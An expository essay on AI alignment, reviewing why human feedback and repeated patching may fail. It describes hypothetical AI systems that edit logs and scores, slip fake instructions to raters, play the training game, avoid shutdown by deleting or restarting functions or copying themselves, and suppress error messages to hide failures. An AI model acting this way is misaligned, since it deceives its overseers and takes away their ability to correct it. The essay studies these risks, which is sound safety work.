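Cotra lists several ways a system might manipulate its recorded scores. It could edit the log of its actions before evaluators see it, or change the software so that a thumbs-down is recorded as a thumbs-up. Good computer security can prevent both. The system could also include in its output what looks like a routine instruction telling contractors to press thumbs-up as an attention check. Security helps less here, because access controls can't block text that contractors must read to do their job.

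Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, discusses an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. In the easy problem, an agent edits the function that calculates its score. In the hard one, it manipulates or deceives the person whose evaluation it is trying to raise. Locking the database addresses only the editing. If the director has been deceived, the score is wrong even when the record is secure. Cotra also considers tampering with records more speculative than softer manipulation, because it is so blatant that people would punish it severely if they found out.

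A veto prevents harm instead of punishing it afterwards. If the director has to approve every plan, no plan with a fault the director recognises will go ahead. This suits a system that makes a few slow decisions in familiar terms. But Byrnes points out that even one person considers several plans a second, or millions a year. At a minute each, a reviewer would need more than eight years of full-time work to get through a million. The director could review only the final proposals, but by then the system has done most of the choosing, as it had with the plan to sell the warehouse. A reviewer may also be unable to understand a plan that relies on concepts the system invented. And a veto works only if the system accepts a refusal. Theorists study whether a system would do so with a formal model called the off-switch game.

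| Design | What it fixes | What can still score well or get through | What would make it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish what people find | Misbehaviour that people often catch | Misbehaviour that people cannot catch | A known chance, above zero, of catching every bad action |
| More evaluators | Random errors and personal quirks | Whatever most people overrate | Errors that differ from person to person |
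| More careful evaluators | Mistakes that time or expertise exposes | Whatever fools the best of them | Evaluators who can recognise any error the system might make |
| Explanations | Faults that a stated reason reveals | Silence about damaging facts, and persuasive but wrong arguments | Cheap, decisive checks and a reward for damaging disclosures |
| Scores given with hindsight | Harm that surfaces late | Harm that stays hidden, and influence over how events look | Harm that becomes obvious before the final score |
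| Frozen ratings | Influence over the raters | Behaviour that the ratings do not cover | Ratings that cover everything the policy can come to do |
| A secure recording channel | Edited logs and scores | Deceiving the evaluator | Sound judgements in the first place |
| A veto on every plan | Plans with recognisable faults | Plans whose faults the reviewer misses | Few plans, in terms the reviewer understands, and a system that accepts refusal |

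### One decision in 100,000

Christiano's "human in the counterfactual loop" is meant to get careful human judgement with less reviewing. In his Arbital essay, a system that needs a judgement first flips a coin that comes up heads, say, one time in 100,000. On heads, the system consults a person, who receives the relevant context and can take hours to answer, even if the decision cannot wait that long. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if it came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

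Suppose a bank's system makes 10 million decisions a day, and random selection sends about 100 of them to a person. At five minutes each, that person can review them in a working day. Reviewing all 10 million with the same care would take about 100,000 people. The sample is also fair as long as the system cannot predict which decisions will be selected, because it then cannot send the reviewer easy cases and hold back the awkward ones.

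This removes much of the hurry and fatigue that weaken ordinary approval. If the bank also decides who answers, the system can no longer take its requests to a lenient deputy or hold them until the afternoon before a holiday. The design can also account for objections that nobody wrote into a rule. Christiano's example is a trading system told to buy anything that will be worth more tomorrow. The asset might be frozen, or the purchase might cause legal or political trouble. A system that predicts human judgement well could anticipate these objections.

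With a very good predictor, any failure comes either from a rare wrong prediction or from a mistake the person would have made too. A weak predictor will make errors that a human overseer would have caught. Christiano suggests testing an AI's predictions by recording the circumstances of some decisions, having people deliberate about them at length, and checking whether the AI or a person working at normal speed better predicts their conclusions. If the AI predicts them better, he thinks the case against automating those decisions becomes much weaker.

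He gives two reasons for not lowering the probability to zero. First, a reviewer consulted once a century would forget what to do, although one person could stay in practice by covering thousands of machines. Second, the predictor needs some data about the reviewer. A good predictor needs less, just as someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can infer that the speaker would object to dropping them.

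The sample mostly misses rare dangers. If one kind of disastrous payment comes up 100 times a year, the chance that the coin sends any of them to a person in that year is about 0.1%. The system then has to infer the objection from other things it knows about people, and if it infers wrongly, the payment goes out. The design also doesn't help when a payment would fool a careful reviewer, because the system would correctly predict the mistaken approval and send the payment. If the system chooses the context that the reviewer sees, it can leave out bad news just as the accounts system could. Christiano accepts that a system that wanted to cut people out of the loop would have many opportunities, and that successful oversight must either close them all or, more likely, ensure that the system has no such motive.

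### Rating the action, not the result

He tries to remove the motive with approval-directed agents. According to Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer can think about consequences when rating an action, but the agent gets no credit for a consequence the overseer would not have expected or wanted.

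Suppose the accounts system could edit the file of scores. A system that aimed for a high recorded score would favor the edit because it would raise that score. An approval-directed system would judge the edit by whether the director would approve of it. The director would object, and the resulting row of tens would play no part in the decision. The same goes for talking the director into a 50-day target, because the plan is rated by the present director, who still wants 30 days. As Byrnes explains, a plan to brainwash the overseer has to win the approval of someone who has not yet been brainwashed.

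The drawback is that the agent cannot easily use good ideas that the overseer would not appreciate. If it plays chess, it makes moves that the overseer thinks are good, so its play is limited by the weaker player, whether that is the agent or the overseer. Christiano suggests several ways to raise that limit. Because most of the ratings are hypothetical, the imagined overseer can think for hours with help from computers and assistants. The overseer can also rate very small steps, such as which line of play to explore next, and billions of sensible small steps might add up to chess far better than the overseer's own. Each agent could then help oversee a more capable successor.

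The overseer should rate outcomes by how much they matter. Christiano describes an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for an unnecessary detour and −100 for a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of −0.01, and the agent takes the detour. Christiano's other suggestion is to rate crossing highly only if the agent knew that the bridge was safe.

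He argues that the design fails gracefully. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent becomes careless, but it doesn't energetically pursue a distorted version of what the overseer wants. Another Arbital essay adds that even a very rough model of people predicts that they would not approve of being killed. A slightly wrong model should still lead the agent to ask people what to do and not manipulate them, which gives them a chance to correct the model's remaining errors.

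According to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky was not convinced, and worried that an agent might learn that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and kill its users because its model predicts they would approve. Christiano thought this would be a comically bad prediction about humans, and expected a capable predictor to at least recognise that it was uncertain. Ryan Carey's objection seems harder to answer. Rough models of people may be safe for the actions people normally take, but an agent that searches for the highest predicted approval may leave that range and find an action on which its model is badly wrong. Optimising any inexact measure selects for its errors, and judging actions instead of outcomes does not prevent this.

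Christiano's partial answer is to apply approval to the agent's internal reasoning as well as its actions. An agent that maximises approval by any internal means might search for actions that the overseer overrates. If it took only reasoning steps that the overseer would approve of, it would not search for them, because the overseer would disapprove of the search. Christiano said that probably the most important question to follow up was whether anyone could build a capable agent this way without goal-directed behaviour emerging. Ordinary training gives developers little control over these reasoning steps. It selects networks that earn approval in test cases, and Christiano notes that these networks need not seek approval in general, just as humans do not reliably maximise their number of offspring.

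Byrnes doubts that Christiano's proposed training methods would produce very powerful systems, but he finds a version of the motive in human pride. Someone who admires an honest mentor might badly want the mentor's good opinion and still refuse to get it by a trick, because they imagine the mentor would be appalled by the plan. Byrnes concludes only that a general intelligence can have this kind of motive. Engineers would still need a learned stand-in for the overseer, since the agent might evaluate trillions of plans, and the stand-in would make its own mistakes and be unreliable on ideas the overseer does not understand. A recent design called MONA, which David Lindner discussed on the podcast AXRP (2025), is less pure and easier to train. It combines a reward for the immediate result of each step with approval for how sensible the step looks in the long run.

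### A different game with the same motive

Cotra's 2022 post makes a general argument about simple safety measures by imagining a company that uses human feedback and automatic scores to train a system to do scientific research by itself. The system would have high situational awareness, so it would notice when deceiving its evaluators got more reward than honesty. Cotra expects training to favour "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the evaluators and ignoring what they want whenever doing so gets more reward.

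Each simple measure then changes which strategy scores best. If the evaluators are thoughtful, the system gains by learning to manipulate thoughtful people. If developers stage temptations, it gains by working out which ones are staged. If they ask it to act as a very wise person would, it can act as its evaluators imagine a wise person acts. If they catch it trying to seize control and give it a large penalty, they may teach it to wait until it can succeed. Honesty would score as well as playing for the highest score only if the developers removed every situation in which the system could see that dishonesty would score better, and even then the scores would not favour honesty.

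Cotra expects the same measures to work well on everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or a system that erratically deletes a codebase. This makes the argument hard to test, because bad behaviour would become rarer whether developers were training it away, as optimists expect, or the system was learning to pass safety tests, as Cotra expects. Cotra also wrote in 2022 that experiments could not settle much because models at the time lacked the creativity and awareness to game their training.

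The argument assumes that the company races ahead, that this form of training scales to very powerful systems, and that the company takes only basic precautions. Cotra adopted these assumptions to see what would follow from them, not as a forecast. She thought that more deliberate measures might help, such as reading a model's motives from its internal workings. Whether a long enough series of simple patches would work is a separate dispute.

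Two commenters questioned whether an incentive to seek reward would produce a motive to seek it. TurnTrout asked why training should produce a system that values reward at all, since neuroscientists know that stimulating their own brains would feel rewarding and don't do it. Cotra replied that the claim was about behaviour, and that training would select systems that act to get the most reward, whatever they ultimately want. The other commenter, Not Relevant, argued that early good habits might last because they would still earn nearly all the available reward. Cotra answered that in almost every complex task, a system could do a little better by thinking about the reward and being slightly less than forthright.

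The disagreement therefore seems to be about how large that advantage is and how reliably training finds it. Cotra said that a run of successful predictions that models would fail to learn the rewarded strategy would be persuasive. For example, researchers might show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. Until someone can make such predictions, we shouldn't count on training to miss the rewarded strategy in a way that suits us. But the argument doesn't establish how often training will find that strategy, and the incentives alone don't support a conclusion as strong as "changes the game and not the motive".

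### Human feedback as a foundation

Cotra considers human feedback better than the usual alternative, which is to train a system on fully automated rewards, for instance for winning games or proving theorems, and hope that it generalises to being helpful. Cotra listed this among the reasons why researchers concerned with safety, including Christiano, had worked on human feedback. An automatic test can check whether a program compiles, but a person can also object that the program does something nobody thought to forbid.

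Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. He agreed that simple versions would run into difficulties and might be unworkable, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might turn on its overseers too quickly for them to respond. But he thought it would be hard to make progress on those problems before anyone had implemented the basic method. More ambitious schemes also have to learn from expensive human judgements, so they need the same techniques.

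Critics charged that RLHF hides problems by producing models that only look well behaved. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, or deliberately use weak evaluators and have stronger ones check the results. That would let them study how a system misleads its overseers while people can still detect it. He also thought most arguments for catastrophe apply only to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond. He thought existing arguments showed it was plausible that a system would behave well in training in order to pursue other aims later, despite simple countermeasures, but could not justify being 90% confident of this rather than 50%.

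Christiano and Cotra therefore disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Both expect plain human feedback to fail at some level of capability. Christiano's defence depends on developers adopting better methods before they reach that level, and Cotra's scenario describes a company that keeps using plain human feedback.

### Help for the evaluator

Most proposals for improving on unaided human feedback give the evaluator AI assistance. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares several of them. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of an AI system, and developers train the next system on the combined answers. In recursive reward modelling, trained assistants help people evaluate a more capable system. In debate, two systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who won.

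Christiano had sketched something similar for approval-directed agents in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*. One learning algorithm proposes each action, and 99% of the time the system takes it. The rest of the time, a second algorithm can challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, and can use other approval-directed agents to help find faults. The second algorithm is meant to point out things the operator would otherwise miss.

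These methods require an evaluator who can reliably judge the smallest parts of a problem, even if they don't understand the whole. Cotra's example of a small enough question is "Does ice float in water?" It is unclear whether anyone can break a question like "Is this action honest and harmless?" into questions that simple. Small errors can also add up. If the director's decision about the warehouse depends on 200 sub-questions, and each answer independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 13%.

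Debate is meant to avoid this. The debaters pursue only the points they dispute, so the director might have to judge just one of the 200. But if the director would misjudge two of them, a dishonest debater will try to steer the argument towards those two. Debate therefore assumes that an honest opponent can expose this in terms the director will accept. Researchers have since tested that assumption with human judges. More generally, debate assumes that what the director believes after hearing both sides is usually true. A shared prejudice could make debate fail even if the opponent is perfectly honest.

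The assistance may also be impractical. Cotra notes that it could be much easier for a system to acquire knowledge than to justify it to people, which would tempt companies to go back to plain approval. An assistant built from the same network as the accounts system might share its ability to spot customers who are about to default, but still be unable to give the director a convincing reason to cut off one who has always paid on time.

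## The argument that patching does not converge

Developers rarely rely on a single remedy. If the accounts system hides a supplier dispute, they add training examples that penalise hiding disputes, and if it then hides a tax demand, they add examples that penalise that too. Each change is a patch, a fix for one observed bad behaviour. Patches often stop the behaviour they target. People disagree about whether a long series of them makes a system behave better in general or keeps moving the fault to places nobody has looked yet.

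### One drug after another

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the pessimistic case in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* with a story about an AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first the system organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then the programmers give it more computing power, which lets it think of more plans, including giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any outcome in which it gives humans heroin. When the system becomes slightly more intelligent, it turns to cocaine. The programmers then penalise every drug on the list of prohibited substances, and the system starts planning research into a new drug that is not on the list.

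The programmers manage to broaden the penalty to cover forcing any psychoactive drug on people. The system plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin. They extend the penalty to machines, and it plans to pay humans to do it. They extend the penalty again, taking care not to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalise persuasion, and it goes back to the garbage. All seems well until the system becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will. It then finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and look after their twitching bodies.

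The programmers in this story have many advantages. They succeed in giving the system a goal, they see its plans before it acts, and for a long time it lets them change its goal. Every patch also does what they intended.

Yudkowsky writes U_i for the system's preferences in round i. Its best available plan is X_i, which people dislike, so they add a penalty P_i:

U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i

The system's best plan is now acceptable. But once the system can consider more plans, the best one under U_{i+1} is the nearest unblocked strategy, X_{i+1}, which closely resembles X_i but differs just enough to escape the penalty.

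Adding a penalty lowers the scores of the plans it covers and leaves every other score unchanged, so the new top-scoring plan resembles the penalized one. Suppose heroin scores 90, cocaine 89 and taking out the garbage 40. A 100-point penalty on heroin lowers its score to −10, but cocaine still scores 89 because it produces the same effect that gave heroin its high score.

Yudkowsky expects this pattern only when three conditions hold. First, the system must choose plans by their consequences, or use some other search in which whatever favoured the blocked plan also favours similar ones. Second, the setting must be too complicated for people to list all the similar plans. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight plays the same role, but nobody can check every chemical that might make people happy. Third, the system must lack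 an exact definition of what people want. Chess has too many plans to list, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need to forbid bad moves one at a time.

Human feedback usually meets the last two conditions, since people use it for complicated goals they cannot define. Critics mostly dispute whether trained systems search for plans in this way. But training is itself a search for behaviour that scores well. If developers penalise one way of hiding bad news, continued training can produce another, even if the system does not plan.

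Yudkowsky also points to people who expect no penalty for following the letter of the law and ignoring its spirit. When lawmakers ban a profitable practice, a similar one that is barely legal often replaces it. He admits that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for an algorithm. A commenter on another essay gave a software example, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when rule changes blocked its strategies, it found similar ones that the new rules allowed.

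### Three bans and an upgrade

We can use the accounts system to see what happens to true value as the number of bans grows. Suppose the system always chooses the plan that the finance director would score highest. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument.

| Plan for reporting unpaid invoices | Approval | True value | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that only 2% will never be paid | 9.6 | 3 | The system chooses it first, and the developers ban it |
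| Give overdue invoices new dates, so that they look recent | 9.3 | 3 | The system chooses it next, and the developers ban it |
| Lend late payers the money to settle their invoices | 9.1 | 2 | The system chooses it next, and the developers ban it |
| Report the invoices honestly | 8.0 | 8 | The system chooses it after the third ban |
| Sell the bad invoices to a company that the firm has secretly promised to repay | 9.5 | 1 | The system thinks of it only after an upgrade, then chooses it |

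The first two bans don't help, and by the third round the true value has fallen from 3 to 2. The third ban raises it to 8. A developer who tests the system at this point finds honest accounts and has good reason to think that the patches worked, as they did for the plans then available to the system. Patching a fixed, finite list of plans must eventually succeed, because each ban removes at least one exploit. But the upgrade adds a plan that serves the same purpose as the banned ones and leaves the firm worse off than before any patching.

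If honest accounts earned 9.7, the system would choose them from the start and again after the upgrade. Developers can therefore also make progress by getting evaluators to give honest work higher scores, though this only protects against exploits that earn less than the new score.

Yudkowsky would prefer a system that chooses only among kinds of plan that people have approved, instead of among all conceivable plans except the forbidden ones. The secret promise to repay would then be off limits until somebody approved that kind of deal. Such a system would also have to forgo good plans of an unfamiliar kind, much as approval-directed agents do.

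### Why some problems resist patches

Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines a problem as patch-resistant if most simple solutions would fail to resolve it and would make it reappear somewhere else. Such a problem may still be solvable. The essay traces patch resistance to two main sources.

One reason patching might not converge is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. For example, a system can usually achieve more if nobody switches it off. Suppose its programmers write a shutdown function, and the system, which can modify itself, deletes the function. The programmers subtract a million points for deleting or blocking it, so the system writes another function that restarts it after the shutdown. They penalise operating after a shutdown, so it builds a second system to carry on the work while it is off. Each penalty blocks one way of avoiding shutdown but leaves the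 system's reason for avoiding it. The same would hold for influence over an evaluator, which is useful to any system whose success depends on that person's approval.

The other source is the complexity of human values. Suppose programmers want a system to do good and start by asking for smiles, because smiles usually go with happiness. The system proposes to hold people's lips in a smile with metal pins. The programmers switch to the brain states that normally cause smiles, and it proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes genetic changes that make the body produce its own opiates. They explain that happiness should come from events that naturally cause it, and it proposes to put everyone in a simulated world. Each description is closer to what the programmers meant but still leaves something out, and the plan that best fits it sacrifices whatever is missing.

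People tend to underestimate how much they leave out because they have short words for complicated things. "Poisonous" is one word, but an exact chemical description of everything that isn't poisonous would be extremely complicated. If a system fully shared our concept of a bad outcome, a single instruction to avoid bad outcomes would replace all the patches.

Early AI research offers a precedent. Researchers who tried to capture everyday reasoning in formal logic needed one special case after another. For example, a burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Causal models, which represent what causes what, later handled all of these cases compactly. Optimists can also draw encouragement from this history, since the special cases ended once researchers found the right structure.

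Yudkowsky doubts that values have a common core, though he thinks mathematical ability does. A system that could prove Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture by itself could probably work out Gödel's theorem too. But a system that has learned to respect people's property may not have learned to respect their privacy. He therefore expects that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one.

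Language models complicate this argument because they learn from human writing and can usually recognise that pinning people's lips into a smile is bad. Their developers therefore do not have to specify human values from scratch, but they still have to make the model act on its concept of a good outcome rather than on its equally usable concept of what an evaluator will approve, and patches can fail to do this too.

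### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, explores this difficulty with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences and predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted video because the actions are too complicated for them to follow. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video in which the diamond appears perfectly safe.

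The system must take the tampering into account to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The developers therefore add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They want the reporter to translate the information in those calculations into human terms, but training might instead produce one that answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Christiano and his co-authors call the good reporter a direct translator and the bad one a human simulator. They analyse training methods as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a case where it could produce a bad reporter.

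The builder first trains the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers, hoping it will stay honest in harder ones. But an honest reporter and a human simulator give the same answers in every simple case, so the training data cannot separate them. If people label even a few cases wrongly, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

So the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer and loses points. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a tireless observer who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter makes no avoidable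 errors in training, but it would miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder then uses AI assistants to teach people such facts. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that debate, amplification and similar methods produce honest assistants. But training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than working out an explanation. A future system might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the resources needed by one that could also explain why. With realistic resources, the vault system could still have information that the best-informed people lack, and the breaker's reporter simulates those people.

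When better data fails, the builder penalises complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, so the penalty should favour the translator. But the dictionary might be very long, because if the system represents the room as atoms or fields, translating that into "there is a diamond on the pedestal" could take more machinery than simulating a person.

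Other people's proposals met similar counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since an honest reporter distinguishes between situations that look the same to people. A bad reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random.

This sequence resembles the list of drugs, but it supports a weaker conclusion. The breaker wins by describing any possible case in which a method fails, however unlikely. The four defeats therefore show that none of the four methods is guaranteed to work, but not how often each would. Christiano and his co-authors found it plausible at first sight that even the simplest method would produce an honest reporter. They also thought that some of the later penalties made a bad reporter's job harder, so the series may have made progress without reaching certainty. Christiano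 put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50%.

A commenter on *Patch resistance* described this as the normal course of theoretical research. Someone who attacks a hard problem finds many promising approaches, each with one thing that doesn't quite work, and usually has to understand the obstacle before getting past it. The Alignment Research Center later tried another approach to the diamond problem, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

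### When feedback hides the faults

Yudkowsky's story assumes that the programmers notice each bad plan. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that human feedback makes the remaining problems harder to notice. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some fix the faults, but others find it easier to stop the software from reporting them, so it fails silently and the executive no longer knows what to fix.

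Wentworth thinks RLHF works in the same way, because training removes the faults that evaluators see and leaves those they overlook. Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which evaluators can see 80. Training removes 76 of the visible faults and none of the hidden ones. This leaves 24 faults, a large improvement, but evaluators can see only 4 of them. The visible faults now give almost no idea of the total, although they gave a fair one before training. This can happen even in weak systems, because it requires only that people overlook some kinds of fault more than others.

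People in organisations hide problems from their managers all the time, and the organisations mostly survive. Wentworth replies to this objection that humanity has survived such failures only because 20th-century technology made it hard to wipe out. But organisations also have checks outside the chain of command. Customers will complain about software that fails silently, and an auditor may find what the finance director missed. Wentworth's argument therefore seems strongest where approval is the only check on the work. Having stronger evaluators examine the results, as Christiano suggested, would be another check.

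Some faults stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. It works as promised, but someone later realises that it can easily be turned into a bomb. The system would have said so if anyone had asked. Leaded petrol did its damage slowly, so a laboratory test would have had to run for decades to reveal it. Even a warning may not help much. A medieval lord who is told that a heap of dung, charcoal and sulphur will explode has no easy and safe way to check, and hearing two advisers disagree about it would not help him find out.

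### Learning the rule behind the patches

Software engineers do not normally fix a fault one instance at a time. Stuart Armstrong applies this to AI in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner adds each colour to the list. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat the list as evidence and learn what the patches have in common, which is that it should not break vases.

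He hopes this could work for much less similar cases. A system might infer that it should not imprison small children from rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people's orders. Even the first patch requires some generalisation, because the robot must recognise white vases in any room and any light.

Whether patching converges depends heavily on how far each patch generalises. Suppose a system has 1,000 undiscovered exploits, and each patch removes half of those that remain. After ten patches, about one is left. But if the system's growing capability triples the number of exploits before each patch, there will be about 58,000 after ten rounds. In this simple model, patching converges only if patches remove exploits faster than growing capability adds them. Even then, a thorough search may find the last remaining exploit.

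Armstrong worried that the system might instead learn to manipulate the human, since a list of things that people noticed and disliked also fits the rule "avoid what people notice". One commenter was more hopeful, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the bad rule will sometimes be simpler. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is a very simple explanation of the data. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with his post.

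A further comment compared the robot with a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase. The child does not conclude that he may break blue ones. A modern language model probably wouldn't either, so the vase example now seems less worrying. A harder problem is whether a system learns to avoid what people dislike or only what they notice, because a system that understands people well also understands what they fail to notice. Experimenters have since tested what models learn from repeated patches.

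### Systems that maximise nothing

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky, in the comments on his essay, that reasonable people would not build such a system. He wrote that telling a machine to maximise something and then excluding bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed". If people cannot explicitly define what they want, he argued, they should build a system that does not maximise anything explicitly defined. He read the drug story as a proof that one approach fails, and was not sure that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed.

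Yudkowsky thought the disagreement was about whether advanced systems will choose the highest-scoring option from a very large range. He thought they would, and that even Christiano's approval-directed agents would once someone worked out the details. He also agreed to state in the essay that the problem depends on this kind of maximising.

Christiano's reply resolves the case of the happiness machine, but it is less reassuring about ordinary human feedback. Although developers who use RLHF do not write down a formula for happiness, they still train systems towards a learned score and add data aimed at particular faults when users complain.

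Alex Turner, who objected to Cotra's argument under the name TurnTrout, thinks we should ask which feedback signals reliably develop good habits of thought, rather than whether a signal would be safe to maximise. In his view, feedback changes how a system thinks, and the system need not pursue the feedback itself. For example, if an AI says that it hates dogs and then denies having said so, a trainer who penalises the lie weakens whatever reasoning produced it and may strengthen a habit of honesty.

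On this view, a patch could achieve much more than Yudkowsky's penalty because it could change what a system tends to care about, not just the score of one plan. But that change could also be for the worse, and the trainer sees only the answer. The same penalty might strengthen either honesty or a habit of lying only when the earlier conversation is out of sight.

One reply to Turner argued that even if a system never pursues its reward, its developers' satisfaction is still a feedback signal. They look at the results, adjust the training and stop when they are satisfied, so the procedure selects for systems that satisfy them. Turner came to agree that developers can't align a system just by checking whether it does good things and adjusting the training, without some theory to interpret what they see. He still wanted a concrete account of how human approval would fail as a training reward.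 Turner's denial that a system must seek approval is compatible with his critics' doubt that developers could tell from its behaviour alone whether it does, and both are well grounded.

### It has worked so far

Defenders of ordinary debugging can point to its record. evhub, who thought well of most current models in 2025, asked whether he would rather trust Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus or a median human if each could work out what it would want after much more learning and reflection. He thought it was close but would probably pick Claude. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep fixing faults, since customers don't want a programming assistant that cheats on its tests. Some people suspect that reward hacking has to be largely solved before systems can become extremely capable, in which case developers would find the remedies in the course of building those systems.

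However, customers can only demand fixes for the faults they discover, so this pressure does not correct the faults that evaluators also miss. A good record is convincing to the extent that someone with better information than the raters has checked the work.

Steven Byrnes, who distinguished the easy and hard problems of wireheading, accepts that debugging works today and expects it to keep working for some time. He describes a boat-racing game in which an AI player scored points by driving in circles while its boat was on fire. Programmers can deal with this by rewarding the boat for passing waypoints or by removing the targets it was circling to hit. Byrnes also expected developers to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model without new ideas.

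Byrnes thinks the method will stop working when a system becomes good enough at planning to take the programmers into account. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, a system that expects its programmers to change its goals can prepare by hiding the fault or copying itself elsewhere. There may be warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at concealment, but he expects developers to train those away and believe they have solved the problem.

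He argues that automating the patching does not help either. Suppose a system's reward combines 100 measurements, and user feedback continually adjusts their weights. If every combination of weights would lead a powerful planner to do something dangerous, choosing among them more cleverly will not produce a safe one.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with future agents that learn almost everything by reinforcement and keep learning while in use. He thinks today's language models inherit much of their decency from the human writing they imitate, so his forecast does not apply to them directly. The forecast is also hard to test in advance because it concerns a threshold, and both he and the optimists would expect a long run of successful patches below it. Fixes that keep working through large increases in capability without further work would be better evidence for the optimists than a long list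 of fixes.

Specialists still disagree widely. In August 2026, Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligent systems was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving strongly disagreed.

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November by warning that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview a few days later (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to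 10% than to 1%.

These estimates reflect Christiano's doubts about patching, but also his fear that laboratories will move too fast and fail to keep their most powerful systems from being stolen. According to Field, he and Hinton called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". As Patel summarises Christiano's position, fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves while their capabilities are rapidly increasing, and people would then have to judge whether that solution was sound.

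## What the formal models prove

Theorists have studied mathematically whether people can judge work they only partly see. A theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, but theorists have to state those assumptions, so readers can check them against a real system.

### An evaluator who reads only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and may then install CUDA, software that lets programs compute on the card. The evaluator sees only a log of messages. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, so that a failed CUDA installation does not appear in the log.

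An agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 more for getting CUDA to work. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, and a further r points, here 1, if it hides the failure. If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees such a log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. The evaluator then values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. If the agent instead leaves the error message visible, the total is −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks 2 points better to the evaluator than showing it, although it is actually 1 point worse.

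| What the agent does after the drivers | Average true value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF favours suppressing errors because the evaluator believes that policy has the highest value. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this, because the open installation looks best once the suspected chance of a hidden failure exceeds 5/(5 + r), or about 83% here.

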